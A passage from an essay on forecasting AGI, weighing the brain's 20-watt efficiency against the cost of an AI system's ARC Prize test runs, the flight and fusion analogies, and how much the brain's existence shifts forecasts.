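The brain also shows that intelligence can run on about 20 watts. At that power, ARC Prize puts the electricity for a person's 90-minute session of games at 0.6 cents, while Astra's runs of the full test cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. The comparison is uneven, because it counts only electricity for the person but the whole price of the service for Astra. Even so, the gap is so large that much more efficient methods must be possible. Byrnes's undiscovered paradigm would be one of them. Kokotajlo's comparison with birds suggests that AGI might not need such a method, because a less efficient design might be enough.

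People define AGI by what humans can do, so any human ability that AI lacks can be a reason to say AGI hasn't been achieved. Success in flight and fusion never depended on matching birds or the Sun. Aeroplanes count as flying even though they still can't match much of what birds do in the air, such as landing on a twig, and a fusion plant doesn't need to resemble a star.

The brain's existence also removes most doubts about whether AGI is possible, but this changes forecasts little. Davidson gave those doubts a 10% weight, and removing it entirely would raise the forecast probability of AGI by only about a ninth. Otherwise, the brain mostly makes forecasts more uncertain. Its working principle could be simple enough to find next year, or researchers could match its abilities with larger versions of current systems and never learn how it works.
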